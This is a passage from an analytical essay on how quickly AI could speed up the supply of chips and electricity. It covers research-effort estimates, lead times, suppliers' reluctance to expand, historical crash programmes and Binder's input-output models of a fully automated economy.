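Research also gets harder over time because researchers find the easy ideas first. When many people work at once, they also duplicate some of each other's work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse account for both effects and calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to fit a century of technological progress into that decade. A laboratory that only doubled or tripled its research effort would gain much less than people might expect.

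They nevertheless think such a decade is more likely than not, because AI could supply far more than 600 times as much effort. In their conservative scenario, total research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They expect that AI would then reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most useful experiments.

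MacAskill and Moorhouse also tested a much more pessimistic assumption, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. Ten million times as much effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster. That would still be enough for a century of progress in a decade, but the calculation doesn't include the effect of ideas getting harder to find. They accept that the case is no longer clear when this effect is included.

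Their forecast is also about average progress across all fields. They note that a century of progress could come mostly from fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics and computer science, even if particle physics or medicine stood still. The average is a reasonable measure of technology as a whole, but it could rise very quickly over a decade while chips and power remain among the slow fields and companies still wait for transformers.

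How well the replies work depends on the technology. Simulation is already good enough to check most of a chip design, so extra thinking can achieve a lot there. Simulation is less reliable for predicting how long a new solar cell will last, because many slow processes can damage the material. Manufacturers shorten lifetime tests by exposing cells to extra heat and moisture, but they still need some evidence from real weather that these tests predict the right failures. AI can't shorten the years of outdoor exposure needed to collect that evidence.

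### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Experiments are only one of the things that can hold back very intelligent AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work 10 to 100 times faster than people. They have no bodies, but they can control laboratory equipment and give people instructions. This scenario is close to cognitive automation. Amodei asks how much they could achieve before something other than intelligence held them back.

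He names five limits. Physical processes take time, for example in hardware and materials science. Data may be missing. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and people's choices restrict what AI can do, as they have restricted nuclear power. Finally, physics sets absolute limits, for example on how many transistors fit on a chip before they become unreliable.

These limits affect chips and power differently. The time a wafer spends in a fab and the lack of data about new defects matter most for chips. For power, laws and local politics matter at least as much. Physics explains rather little of today's shortage, since TSMC could make far more chips with its current technology if it had more machines.

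Amodei nonetheless expects AI to find ways round many of the limits over time, and he considers it just as implausible that greater intelligence would add very little. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel, and he thinks AI could make them at least ten times more frequent.

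The equivalent for a fab might be an instrument that detects a hidden defect soon after the faulty step, so that engineers don't have to wait for a finished wafer. In the example with six rounds of experiments and AI doing the desk work, the programme would take 6.6 months instead of 18.6 if engineers got each round's results after one month instead of three. But somebody would first have to develop, build and install the instrument. The gains from AI could therefore be much smaller in its first year in a fab than in its fifth.

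### Slow adoption

Even a proven improvement does not raise output until companies use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as "normal technology", divide technological change into three stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into a useful product (innovation), and the rest of the economy gradually adopts it (diffusion). A review in the online journal Jotwell gives an example from legal work. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

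Each stage between research and output has its own speed limit, according to slides that Narayanan prepared for the World Bank. In the figures he cites, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Slow adoption can also hold back the technology, because AI has to learn some tasks by doing them in the real world. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on real roads to make the cars safer, but could put more cars on the road only as the cars became safer.

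Narayanan also compares AI with the electrification of factories. Many early adopters replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and left the old shafts and belts in place. The largest gains came decades later, after manufacturers had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories to suit.

The chip industry may adopt AI faster than this comparison suggests. An improvement at ASML, TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory would reach most of the supply chain for AI chips without having to spread through millions of firms. These companies also earn a great deal from every extra wafer. AMD quickly adopted some of OpenAI's circuit changes. But most chip companies are cautious about new AI design tools, and would probably be at least as careful with AI that controls a running fab.

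Adoption is likely to be slower in electricity supply. Thousands of utilities, local authorities and regulators decide on power plants and lines, and many of them gain little from acting quickly. A utility that approves a new transformer supplier takes the blame if a transformer fails, while data centres get most of the benefit if it works. Investors are also cautious about expanding factories, for financial reasons that better research would not remove.

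More capable AI could be easier to adopt. Companies have to reorganise their work around most new tools, but AI that can do any desk job could join an existing team much like a new employee. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from a slow start. She writes that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that AI won't necessarily keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is a fair objection to a twenty-year forecast, but it has less force over the next two years, when companies will still be starting to adopt AI.

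### Changing the process instead of speeding it up

The arguments for slow growth mostly assume that production methods stay fixed, but companies can change them in the long run. Forethought describes a theory by the economist Charles Jones, who suggests that inputs replace each other poorly in the short run because companies have organised production around their current mix. If one input becomes abundant, companies eventually invent methods that make better use of it. The elasticity of substitution then rises towards one, and the limit on how much research can raise output disappears.

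Forethought suggests that AI could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, since this would mostly mean writing different software and running different experiments. A fab can't change its methods so quickly. If AI invents a process that needs fewer EUV steps, the fab may have to replace some machines, move others and learn to get a good yield from the new process. This work takes up production-line time that could otherwise be used to make chips.

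Some changes could still be fast if they use equipment that manufacturers already make in large numbers. A data centre that can't get a gas turbine until 2029 may be able to run on solar panels and batteries within one or two years. A chip designer can use less silicon for the same computing work without changing the factory. A completely new kind of lithography would probably take much longer, since even High-NA EUV, which builds on existing machines, took ASML more than ten years.

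AI might find a much simpler method that nobody has thought of, but calculation can sometimes show that a technology is possible long before anyone builds it. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Better engineering and more money could have shortened that gap, but engineers would still have had to build the pumps and engines and carry out test flights.

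Very few people have estimated how long such a gap would last with abundant AI workers. In July 2026, Epoch AI knew of only one public attempt for a specific technology, and it dealt with solar power rather than chips.

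## How far can money and urgency shorten the lead times?

Companies can often build faster without new technology by paying for night shifts, ordering machines before they are sure they need them, or asking a government to waive a permit. AI companies have more money for this than companies in almost any other industry. But they also want to build on a much larger scale than before, and Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this would lengthen their lead times.

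### Why larger projects take longer

A small AI company can rent chips within days. A company that wants tens of thousands of chips usually has to buy them and wait for delivery. If it wants hundreds of thousands, it needs a new data centre. As its demand grows further, it needs a new power plant, and eventually more chips than the world's fabs can make. Epoch AI estimated the lead time at each level of a company's total investment in computing.

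| What the company needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Many more machines in existing fabs | $30 billion | About 2 years |
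| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investment rises roughly a thousandfold from the second row to the last, and the lead time grows by about four years. Epoch AI summarizes this as one extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in investment.

Longer lead times slow growth only if companies wait for the results of one investment before making the next. Epoch AI expects them to wait, because nobody knows how profitable more computing will be. A company that expanded a thousandfold at once could lose hundreds of billions of dollars, so investors will prefer gradual expansion.

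In 2025, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI projects that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

A simplified calculation shows where the five years come from. Each step is a 2.2-fold increase in computing, which is about 0.34 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it adds 0.34 years to the lead time. The first step takes 1.34 years instead of one, the second 1.68 and the fifth 2.7. After five steps, OpenAI would have almost $800 billion worth of computing and would have waited about five extra years in total.

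If OpenAI instead ordered each step without waiting for the previous one, the delays would not add up. It would lose less than two years in total, and could avoid even that by ordering earlier. Epoch AI is also unsure whether each tenfold increase adds a full year. In one place it gives eight months, and it considers four months plausible. With these figures, the same calculation gives a delay of about 3.4 and 1.7 years, respectively, for the trillion dollars.

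### Spending since 2025

Spending has not slowed so far. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $89 billion in the quarter ending in July 2026, 117% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Targets 2.5 Times Current Substrate Capacity Over Three Years* (2026). OpenAI's spending on computing grew by about the same percentage between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

This doesn't refute Epoch AI's model, which implies only a small slowdown in the first year, from 2.2-fold growth to between 1.8- and 2-fold. Nvidia's revenue also comes from many customers and reflects higher prices as well as more chips. And the chips it sold in mid-2026 came from fabs that TSMC had decided to build years earlier, so the longest lead times would not affect these figures yet.

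The order of the limits in the table fits what has happened since. The largest cloud companies now each spend more than $100 billion on AI infrastructure, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, and they are waiting for wafers and memory. The assumption that buyers take the steps one at a time looks weaker, since some of ASML's customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030.

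### Why suppliers hold back

A supplier has to guess what demand will be when its new factory opens. A leading-edge memory fab takes three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output, according to TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*. A company that breaks ground in December 2026 will therefore sell most of its chips in the 2030s, when AI companies may be buying far more or far less.

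Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and will earn $30 billion over its life if demand stays high, but only $10 billion if there is a glut. If the company puts the chance of high demand at 60%, the fab will earn $22 billion on average, a profit of $2 billion. But the company also faces a 40% chance of losing $10 billion. A company that has barely survived earlier gluts may reasonably decide not to build.

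Memory makers had a glut in early 2023, when the industry held 31 weeks' worth of unsold chips, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Samsung delayed a large new fab in Pyeongtaek during the downturn. It has since resumed construction and brought the schedule forward by about six months, which is a small gain given how much more it now earns from every chip.

Samsung said its memory prices rose 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported a forecast that contract prices for DRAM would rise another 58% to 63% in the second. IDC (2026), a market research firm, describes the manufacturers' restraint as deliberate "capacity discipline", in which they let prices reflect the shortage instead of making as many chips as possible. Three companies control about 95% of the supply, so each profits when the others limit production.

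But restraint is only part of the explanation. CSIS reports that Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new facilities in South Korea, and that Micron is building two fabs in Idaho that will open in 2027 at the earliest. High prices persuaded the companies to build, but can't bring the new fabs into production in 2026 because the companies started too late. SK Hynix's chief executive expects demand to outpace supply by 2030 even with the new fabs. The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market* warns instead of a brutal bust once the new capacity opens. As long as both outcomes seem possible, memory makers have a reason to build less than their customers want.

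Turbine makers have a similar history. In the early 2000s, GE, Siemens and others expanded their factories, expecting electricity demand to soar. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay says that demand then collapsed and the overcapacity almost bankrupted them. It estimates that, at usual profit margins, a new factory for turbines or transformers is worth building only if AI's demand lasts 10 to 30 years. This helps explain why GE Vernova plans to expand by only half between 2026 and 2030, although its prices have risen almost as much in one year.

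Government money doesn't always overcome this caution. In 2022, Intel announced a large chip factory in Ohio that would start production in 2025, and the US government later awarded the company billions of dollars in subsidies. In February 2025, Intel postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031 because it was short of money and customers.

### Customers who pay in advance

A customer can take over the supplier's risk by paying in advance, and AI companies could easily afford to. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the three main turbine makers expected to earn about $100 billion over five years from 100 GW of turbines. If AI companies paid twice as much, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the manufacturers' investment at 2025 rates. Chip factories also look cheap compared with what customers pay for AI chips. TSMC invested about $150 billion in the five years to 2025, less than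 Nvidia now takes in from data centres in two quarters.

Nvidia has started to pay for its suppliers' expansion. In July 2026 it agreed to prepay the packaging company Amkor for more capacity in the United States (Hsiao, 2026, *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands*). In October it announced agreements with six suppliers, including Amkor. The table lists their plans, mostly as described in *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍* (张). Substrates are the small boards that connect a chip module to a circuit board. Optical engines turn electrical signals into light so that chips can exchange data faster.

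| Supplier | Product or service | Expansion | New capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Substrates | More from existing plants, then upgrades and a new plant | From 2026, with a large share for Nvidia by 2028 |
| KYEC | Chip testing | New US site, with $1.1 billion prepaid | From April 2027 |
| Unimicron | Substrates | Larger plant in Taiwan | From the second quarter of 2027, in full by mid-2028 |
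| SPIL | Optical engines | 15-fold, then double that | Mid-2027 and end of 2028 |
| IBIDEN | Substrates | One plant's capacity tripled, with billions prepaid | From early 2028 |
| Amkor | Advanced packaging | More than fourfold | By the end of 2028 |

In November, NVIDIA also reached an agreement with the Taiwanese substrate maker Kinsus. Kinsus will start the extra production in the second half of 2027 and aims to have all the new capacity in place by the third quarter of 2028. AMD has also invested in its suppliers' capacity, according to *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026).

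Most of the new capacity will arrive one to two years after the announcements. The quickest expansions are at suppliers that can use existing plants or had already started to build. Nvidia's target for substrates is 2.5 times today's capacity in three years, or growth of about 36% a year. By comparison, its data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026. Suppliers have responded to Nvidia's money mainly by building more and starting sooner. Nvidia is also paying for capacity well in advance, since large buyers had already reserved substrates through 2028 by August and were pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030 (Wang, 2026, *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills*).

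None of the six companies makes processor wafers, memory chips or EUV machines. In 2012, the chipmakers Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of ASML and promised it €1.38 billion for research, partly to get EUV machines sooner. EUV entered mass production only in 2018 and 2019. It might have taken longer without the money, but six or seven years is far longer than any of Nvidia's suppliers expects to need.

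### What crash programmes achieved

People have sometimes built factories much faster than usual. The famous cases are mostly successes, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what usually happens.

xAI set up the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, compared with the one to two years that Epoch AI considers typical. The company used an empty factory, so it already had a building, and it bought chips that Nvidia was making in large numbers. Most of the time it saved was in fitting out the building and installing the computers. Gas turbines let it start without waiting for a larger grid connection. Neither shortcut would help with a transmission line or an EUV factory. They are also harder to use for the very largest data centres. Meta has plenty of money, but Epoch AI expected its Hyperion site, with more than 1.5 GW, to take four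 to five years.

Tesla reported that its Shanghai car factory took 168 working days in 2019, or about eight months, from the first permits to completion. The city granted permits quickly, and Chinese banks lent much of the money. But the factory was mainly a copy of a working production line in California, where Tesla had spent the previous two years learning to make the same car. The Shanghai factory also imported most of its parts at first.

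TSMC also copied a working process in Arizona, and still needed about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. Its first fab in Japan, in Kumamoto, is a better example of how much urgency can shorten the wait. Construction began in April 2022, builders worked day and night, and the Japanese government paid a large part of the cost. The fab started volume production in December 2024, two years and eight months after construction began. It makes older types of chips that don't need EUV, so a leading-edge fab would probably take longer even with the same effort.

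American aircraft production in the Second World War grew faster than any chip company plans to grow. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling output every year on average. The government stopped civilian car production in early 1942, which freed factories, workers and materials for the war. AI companies could get a similar one-off gain by taking wafers from phone makers.

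New aircraft factories still took time to reach full output. Ford broke ground on its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in April 1941 and finished its first complete aircraft in the autumn of 1942, but did not reach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944. Another company had already designed the bomber and flown it in 1939. Ford needed three years because workers had to learn to make a complicated product in large numbers. A fab takes about as long today, for a similar reason.

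The closest parallel to EUV machines is wartime machine tools, which every new arms factory needed. American output rose about sixfold between 1939 and 1942. The government helped by ordering tools before it knew which factories would use them, much as Nvidia now reserves capacity. However, hundreds of companies made machine tools and other metalworking firms could help them, whereas hardly any company outside ASML's supply chain could make a mirror for an EUV machine.

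The Manhattan Project is the best evidence that urgency can also speed up a completely new technology. Scientists in Chicago achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, and less than two years later a full-size reactor was making plutonium at Hanford, Washington. The government built several kinds of plants at once because it didn't know which would work, and it forced Hanford's residents off their land. Chipmakers could also try several methods at once, but their goal would be harder because a fab has to make millions of working chips that customers can afford. The first plutonium bombs each needed only a few kilograms of material, at almost any price.

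The design of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 is the closest parallel to AI-assisted design. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and US regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. Scientists had prepared for this with years of research on related viruses and on mRNA, the molecule the vaccine uses. Companies overlapped the stages of testing and began large-scale production before they knew whether the vaccines worked, because governments had paid them in advance. But they still had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus and for doctors to watch for side effects for about two months.

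A fab could use the same approach by building its second production line before the first reaches a good yield, but it would still have to wait for its test wafers. Even advance payment couldn't prevent shortages further up the supply chain. Pfizer halved its 2020 production target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because it could not get enough suitable raw materials.

None of these cases faced the main obstacle to building a transmission line, which is getting consent from many landowners and authorities. Germany came closer to facing it in 2022, when it had to replace Russian gas. Parliament passed a law that shortened public consultation and waived some environmental assessments. The country's first import terminal for liquefied gas opened in Wilhelmshaven about ten months after the government decided to build one. But the terminal was an existing ship and needed only one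 port and a short pipeline, so a transmission line hundreds of kilometres long would still have taken much longer.

### Where money and law can help

Money shortens lead times most when a supplier can copy equipment it already uses and has a building to put it in. This is true of packaging, substrates, chip testing and ordinary data centres. With enough money, their lead times of one to two years could probably fall to between six months and a year. Turbine makers can also add machines to existing plants if someone guarantees the orders. The Kumamoto project suggests a saving of less than a year on a new wafer fab, compared with Arizona.

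Changes in the law could save much more time on power lines and grid connections. Federal environmental reviews in the United States took an average of about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI. A government willing to override objections could cut the time for a new transmission line from seven years or more to about three. China's State Grid took about three years to build its line from Xinjiang, and the builders of SunZia expected to need about as long. But residents would lose their say, and the line would still need transformers.

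Governments could also direct scarce goods to AI, as the United States directed steel and factories to the war. But in 2026, the political pressure is to keep supplies available to other buyers. CSIS reports that nine industry associations asked the US government to intervene in the memory shortage, and electronics groups want it to ensure that consumer companies get a share of existing supply. The three memory makers oppose intervention, arguing that it could distort the market.

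More money or different laws would hardly shorten some waits. A wafer would still spend months in the fab, and engineers would still need several rounds of experiments to bring a new process to a good yield. Over the next two years, ASML probably still couldn't make many more EUV machines than it already plans to, because Zeiss would first have to make more of the optics.

Money spent now could still make a difference in the early 2030s. An EUV machine costs very roughly $250 million, so 30 extra machines would cost about $7.5 billion, or 8% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter. Customers could commit to buying the machines even if they end up not needing them, which would give ASML and Zeiss a reason to start new buildings before demand is certain.

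## How fast could industry grow if AI and robots did all the work?

However much AI companies pay, they can't increase the total number of people available to build factories and work in them. Full automation would remove this limit, because factories could make robots to do the work. Most researchers who have tried to calculate how fast such an economy could grow with today's technology estimate that its physical output would double roughly every year. Today's industrial economies take decades to double theirs.

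### Forethought's three stages

In a Forethought note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work but AI directs them, and people who have lost desk jobs could move to factories and building sites. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

Tenfold growth is a little more than three doublings, so output would double about every 11 months if the growth took three years, and every 18 months if it took five. This is close to the pace they expect from robot factories, although the number of workers could hardly grow in the first stage. Companies would need much better methods and many more machines as well as good management. For chips and electricity the estimate seems too optimistic, because even perfectly directed workers would have to wait years for fabs,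 turbines and power lines.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year. A simple way to estimate a doubling time like this is to calculate how soon a robot earns back its price. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from a price of about $100,000 for the best humanoid robots and calculates a return of 200% a year, so a robot would pay for itself within six months. The stock of robots could grow even faster at first, since outside investors would add their own money. But a robot earns nothing without tools, materials, electricity and a place to work. A growing economy has to produce more of those too, so a robot's payback time alone is a poor guide to how fast robots and everything they need could double together.

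The third stage is nanotechnology, which Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls atomically precise manufacturing. Tiny machines would build things, including copies of themselves, almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar think such machines could eventually copy themselves within days or weeks. They base this partly on experience curves, which show products getting cheaper as producers make more of them, and partly on biology. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than 48 hours, and one species of bacterium doubles in less than ten minutes, so very fast self-copying is physically possible. But duckweed produces only more of itself, and nobody has designed a machine that copies itself as fast and also makes chips or power lines.

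### What an input-output table contains

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more detailed calculation. Damon Binder is a physicist by training and works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The article draws on his four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses government data on what each industry needs from the others.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed such input-output tables in the 1930s. One entry in a table might give the value of the electricity that goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and another might give the value of the aluminium that goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. In 1945, Leontief used his tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables describe about 400 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the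 machines and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

With these data, Binder can trace everything a new factory requires, everything those inputs require, and so on back to the mines. He then calculates the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which the economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

### Two industries that build each other

A toy economy shows how the calculation works. It has only two industries, one that makes machines and one that makes electricity, and robots already do all the work.

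- Each new machine takes half a unit of electricity to make.
- A machine factory needs half a machine of equipment for every machine it makes per year.
- A power station needs two machines for every unit of electricity it makes per year.

Suppose the factories make *m* machines a year. They need *m*/2 machines and *m*/2 units of electricity, and the power stations need *m* machines to generate that electricity. The economy therefore has 1.5*m* machines and adds *m* new ones each year. Its growth rate is *m*/(1.5*m*), or 0.67 a year, and its doubling time is 0.693/0.67, or just over one year.

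To grow at this rate, the economy must keep two-thirds of its machines in power stations and one-third in factories. If more of them were in factories, some would stand idle for lack of electricity, and if more were in power stations, the economy would make fewer machines.

The growth rate depends on how quickly machines wear out, how many hours they run, and how long they take to install. If 10% of them wear out each year, growth falls to 0.57. If both industries run their machines for twice as many hours, each machine produces twice as much, and growth (without wear) rises to 1.33. If a new machine takes a year to install, the machines that start work today come from last year's smaller output, so 1.5*g* = e^(−*g*). This gives a growth rate of 0.43 and a doubling time of 1.6 years.

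For hundreds of industries, the same reasoning gives the equation

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *Ax* is the part that other industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is new equipment for growth. A computer finds the growth rate *g* and the mix of industries that make both sides of the equation equal.

### Today's methods without human workers

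In the first part of the series, Binder keeps every production method as it was in 2017 and replaces only the workers. He assumes a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock. At a wage of $30 an hour, it does work worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The AI controlling the robots runs in data centres, where one server with eight AI chips replaces more than a hundred workers. This last figure relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

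The cost of robots and computing has little effect on growth, because most of the economy's equipment is still ordinary machinery, buildings and power plants. The economy could grow by 85% a year if labour were free, and by 79% with robots and computing at their estimated cost. Even if both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in 1.5 years.

These rates assume emergency utilisation, in which every plant runs day and night, as in wartime, except when it stops for maintenance. The table adds further costs one by one.

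| What the model includes | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Saving at the rate a standard economic model recommends | 0.32 | 26 months |

The construction lags in the table average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A building that takes a year to finish has a six-month lag because its materials arrive gradually and wait half that time on average. If every building took four years, somewhat longer than TSMC took to build and equip its first Arizona fab, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, and the economy would still double in 1.4 years.

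American data don't seem unusually favourable. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for other rich countries and found an average growth rate of 0.54 at today's working hours, the same as for the United States in those data. Germany had the lowest rate, 0.39, which means a doubling time of 1.8 years.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

An economy can grow at its Von Neumann rate only if it has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and construction would rise from 5% to almost 20%. The second part of the series calculates how long the United States would need to shift to this mix.

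Suppose the toy economy starts with 100 machines, 90 in power stations and 10 in factories. The power stations produce 45 units of electricity a year, but households use 35 of them and won't give any up. That leaves ten units for growth, along with the 20 power station machines that produce them and the ten factory machines. This part of the economy grows at the full rate of 0.67, so after *t* years the whole economy produces 35 + 10e^(0.67*t*) units of electricity. Total output takes 2.6 years to double for the first time, 1.5 years for the second and 1.2 for the third. Each doubling is faster because the growing part makes up a larger share of the total.

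The full model gives similar results. Binder groups the economy into 71 industries and looks for the best investment plan that keeps households at or above today's standard of living. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the essential industries, since they are already large and need a lot of equipment. The next table shows how long they take to double when the economy reinvests up to a given share of its output.

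| Share reinvested | Average construction lag | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years later |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years later |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years later |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years later |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 3 years later |

Under the most plausible combinations of assumptions, the first doubling takes four to five years. Reinvesting more than about 70% hardly helps, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand faster. Tearing down unneeded buildings for their materials saves a few months at most, because people still use most buildings and a house contains little that a factory needs.

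The shortage of power for AI could end long before the economy first doubled, even with other growing industries competing for the same electricity. Data centres use well under a tenth of American electricity, so a 10% increase in total generation could more than double their supply if they got all of it. In the toy economy, which has no construction lags, electricity output rises by 10% in about seven months.

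### Factories designed for free labour

The first two parts of Binder's model assume that robots would work in factories designed for people. The third part assumes factories without the things only people need. For example, the lunches a mining company buys for its workers are listed in input-output tables as an input to ore, but an automated mine would need no lunches, offices or personnel department. If construction were also as fast as in the best current projects, the economy could grow at a continuous rate of 0.88 a year, doubling in less than ten months.

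Better management would add little. Plants at the 90th percentile of productivity make about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, but only around a third of this gap seems to come from things that AI could fix, such as poor management or outdated software. Fixing them would raise the average factory's output by 10% to 15%. The gain could be larger, since AI might manage factories better than the best people do, but 10% to 15% is far below the tenfold increase in Forethought's first stage.

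Cheaper, less durable equipment would help more. Suppose an economy needs either 1.5 machines that last 30 years for each machine it makes per year, or 1.2 simpler machines that last 10 years. At an interest rate of 5%, the durable equipment costs 1.5 × (0.05 + 0.033), or 0.125 a year, and the simple kind costs 1.2 × (0.05 + 0.1), or 0.18, so companies today would choose the durable machines. But an economy that reinvests everything grows at a rate of 1/1.5 − 0.033, or 63% a year, with the durable machines and 1/1.2 − 0.1, or 73%, with the simple ones. When output roughly doubles every year, a factory built today will be a tiny part of the economy in ten years, so it matters little whether it still works.

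Free labour also makes some old methods attractive again. Since the 1940s, manufacturers have steadily replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the amount of equipment needed to make each tonne of steel. As a result, the Von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947. A fast-growing robot economy would often do better with a 1947 steel mill, which needs more workers but less machinery.

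The redesigned factories raise growth to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year. A separate calculation covers the 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare, and also allows old methods. It gives up to 1.84. The central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. This is much less certain than the results of the first part, partly because the figures for how far engineers could slim down each kind of equipment are guesses by Anthropic's AI model Claude, not based on any measurements.

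### Why today's solar panels would slow an electric economy

The fourth part is about limits that even much better technology would face, starting with energy. Energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. A system with a payback time of *T* years can't grow faster than 1/*T* a year, even if it uses all its energy to build more of itself, so its doubling time is at least 0.693*T* years.

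In the automated economy with today's energy sources, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time of any industry, at about 40 days. A gas-fired power plant needs little equipment for the electricity it generates but burns fuel for as long as it runs, while a solar plant needs no fuel but can't produce anything until all its panels have been made. If the whole economy ran on electricity from today's solar panels, power generation would have a payback time of 1.6 years. Ignoring construction lags, the switch to solar would cut the economy's maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 a year and raise its doubling time from about 7 months to 17.

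Batteries would slow it further. In the first part, which uses less favourable assumptions, an economy that runs on solar panels with four hours of storage at the costs expected for 2030 grows at a rate of 0.45 a year. The rate is 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.79 for today's mix. Binder treats each source as if it supplied the whole grid. A real grid would combine several sources, but it might also need much more than four hours of storage.

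### A solar panel that lasts one year

Most of the material in a solar panel is there to protect it outdoors for 25 years or more. An economy that doubles within months could use something much lighter. The series proposes a plastic film like the sheets farmers lay over fields. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The film and staples together weigh about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a conventional panel.

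Making a square metre of panel takes about 4.1 megajoules (MJ) of energy. In a sunny place, that area receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight over day and night. If the film turns 25% of this into electricity and a fifth of that is lost to dust, heat and other causes, the panel delivers 40 watts, or 3.5 MJ a day. It would therefore take about 1.2 days to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

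Adding cables, voltage converters, a 1,000-kilometre power line and cheap iron-air batteries raises the payback time of the whole system to about 10 days. The cables, converters and power line account for almost two-thirds of this.

The factories that make all these parts take energy to build as well. In today's economy this hardly matters, because a factory spreads the energy over decades of production. In an economy that grows at a rate *g*, the average factory has been running for only 1/*g*, so each product has to carry more of the energy. For this system, the payback time including factories is 10.4 + 154*g* days, with *g* measured per day. At the fastest possible growth, *g* times the payback time equals one, so

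154*g*² + 10.4*g* = 1.

The solution is *g* = 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories raise the doubling time to 16 days. With factories as equipment-heavy as today's, it would be about a month.

These figures are a limit for energy only. If energy were free and all other industries stayed as they are in the model, the economy's growth rate would rise from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, which means it would double every five and a half months. For the whole economy to double within weeks, machine tools, steel, robots and everything else would need similar improvements.

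The design also assumes decades of engineering progress. The fragile perovskite layers and one of the battery's catalysts would have to survive a year outdoors, and researchers have tested the catalyst for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, several times the world's current power use, though seawater could supply more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. The calculation is good evidence that physics allows solar power to grow very fast, but it gives no reason to expect such growth soon after AI takes over the engineering.

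### Where would the robots come from?

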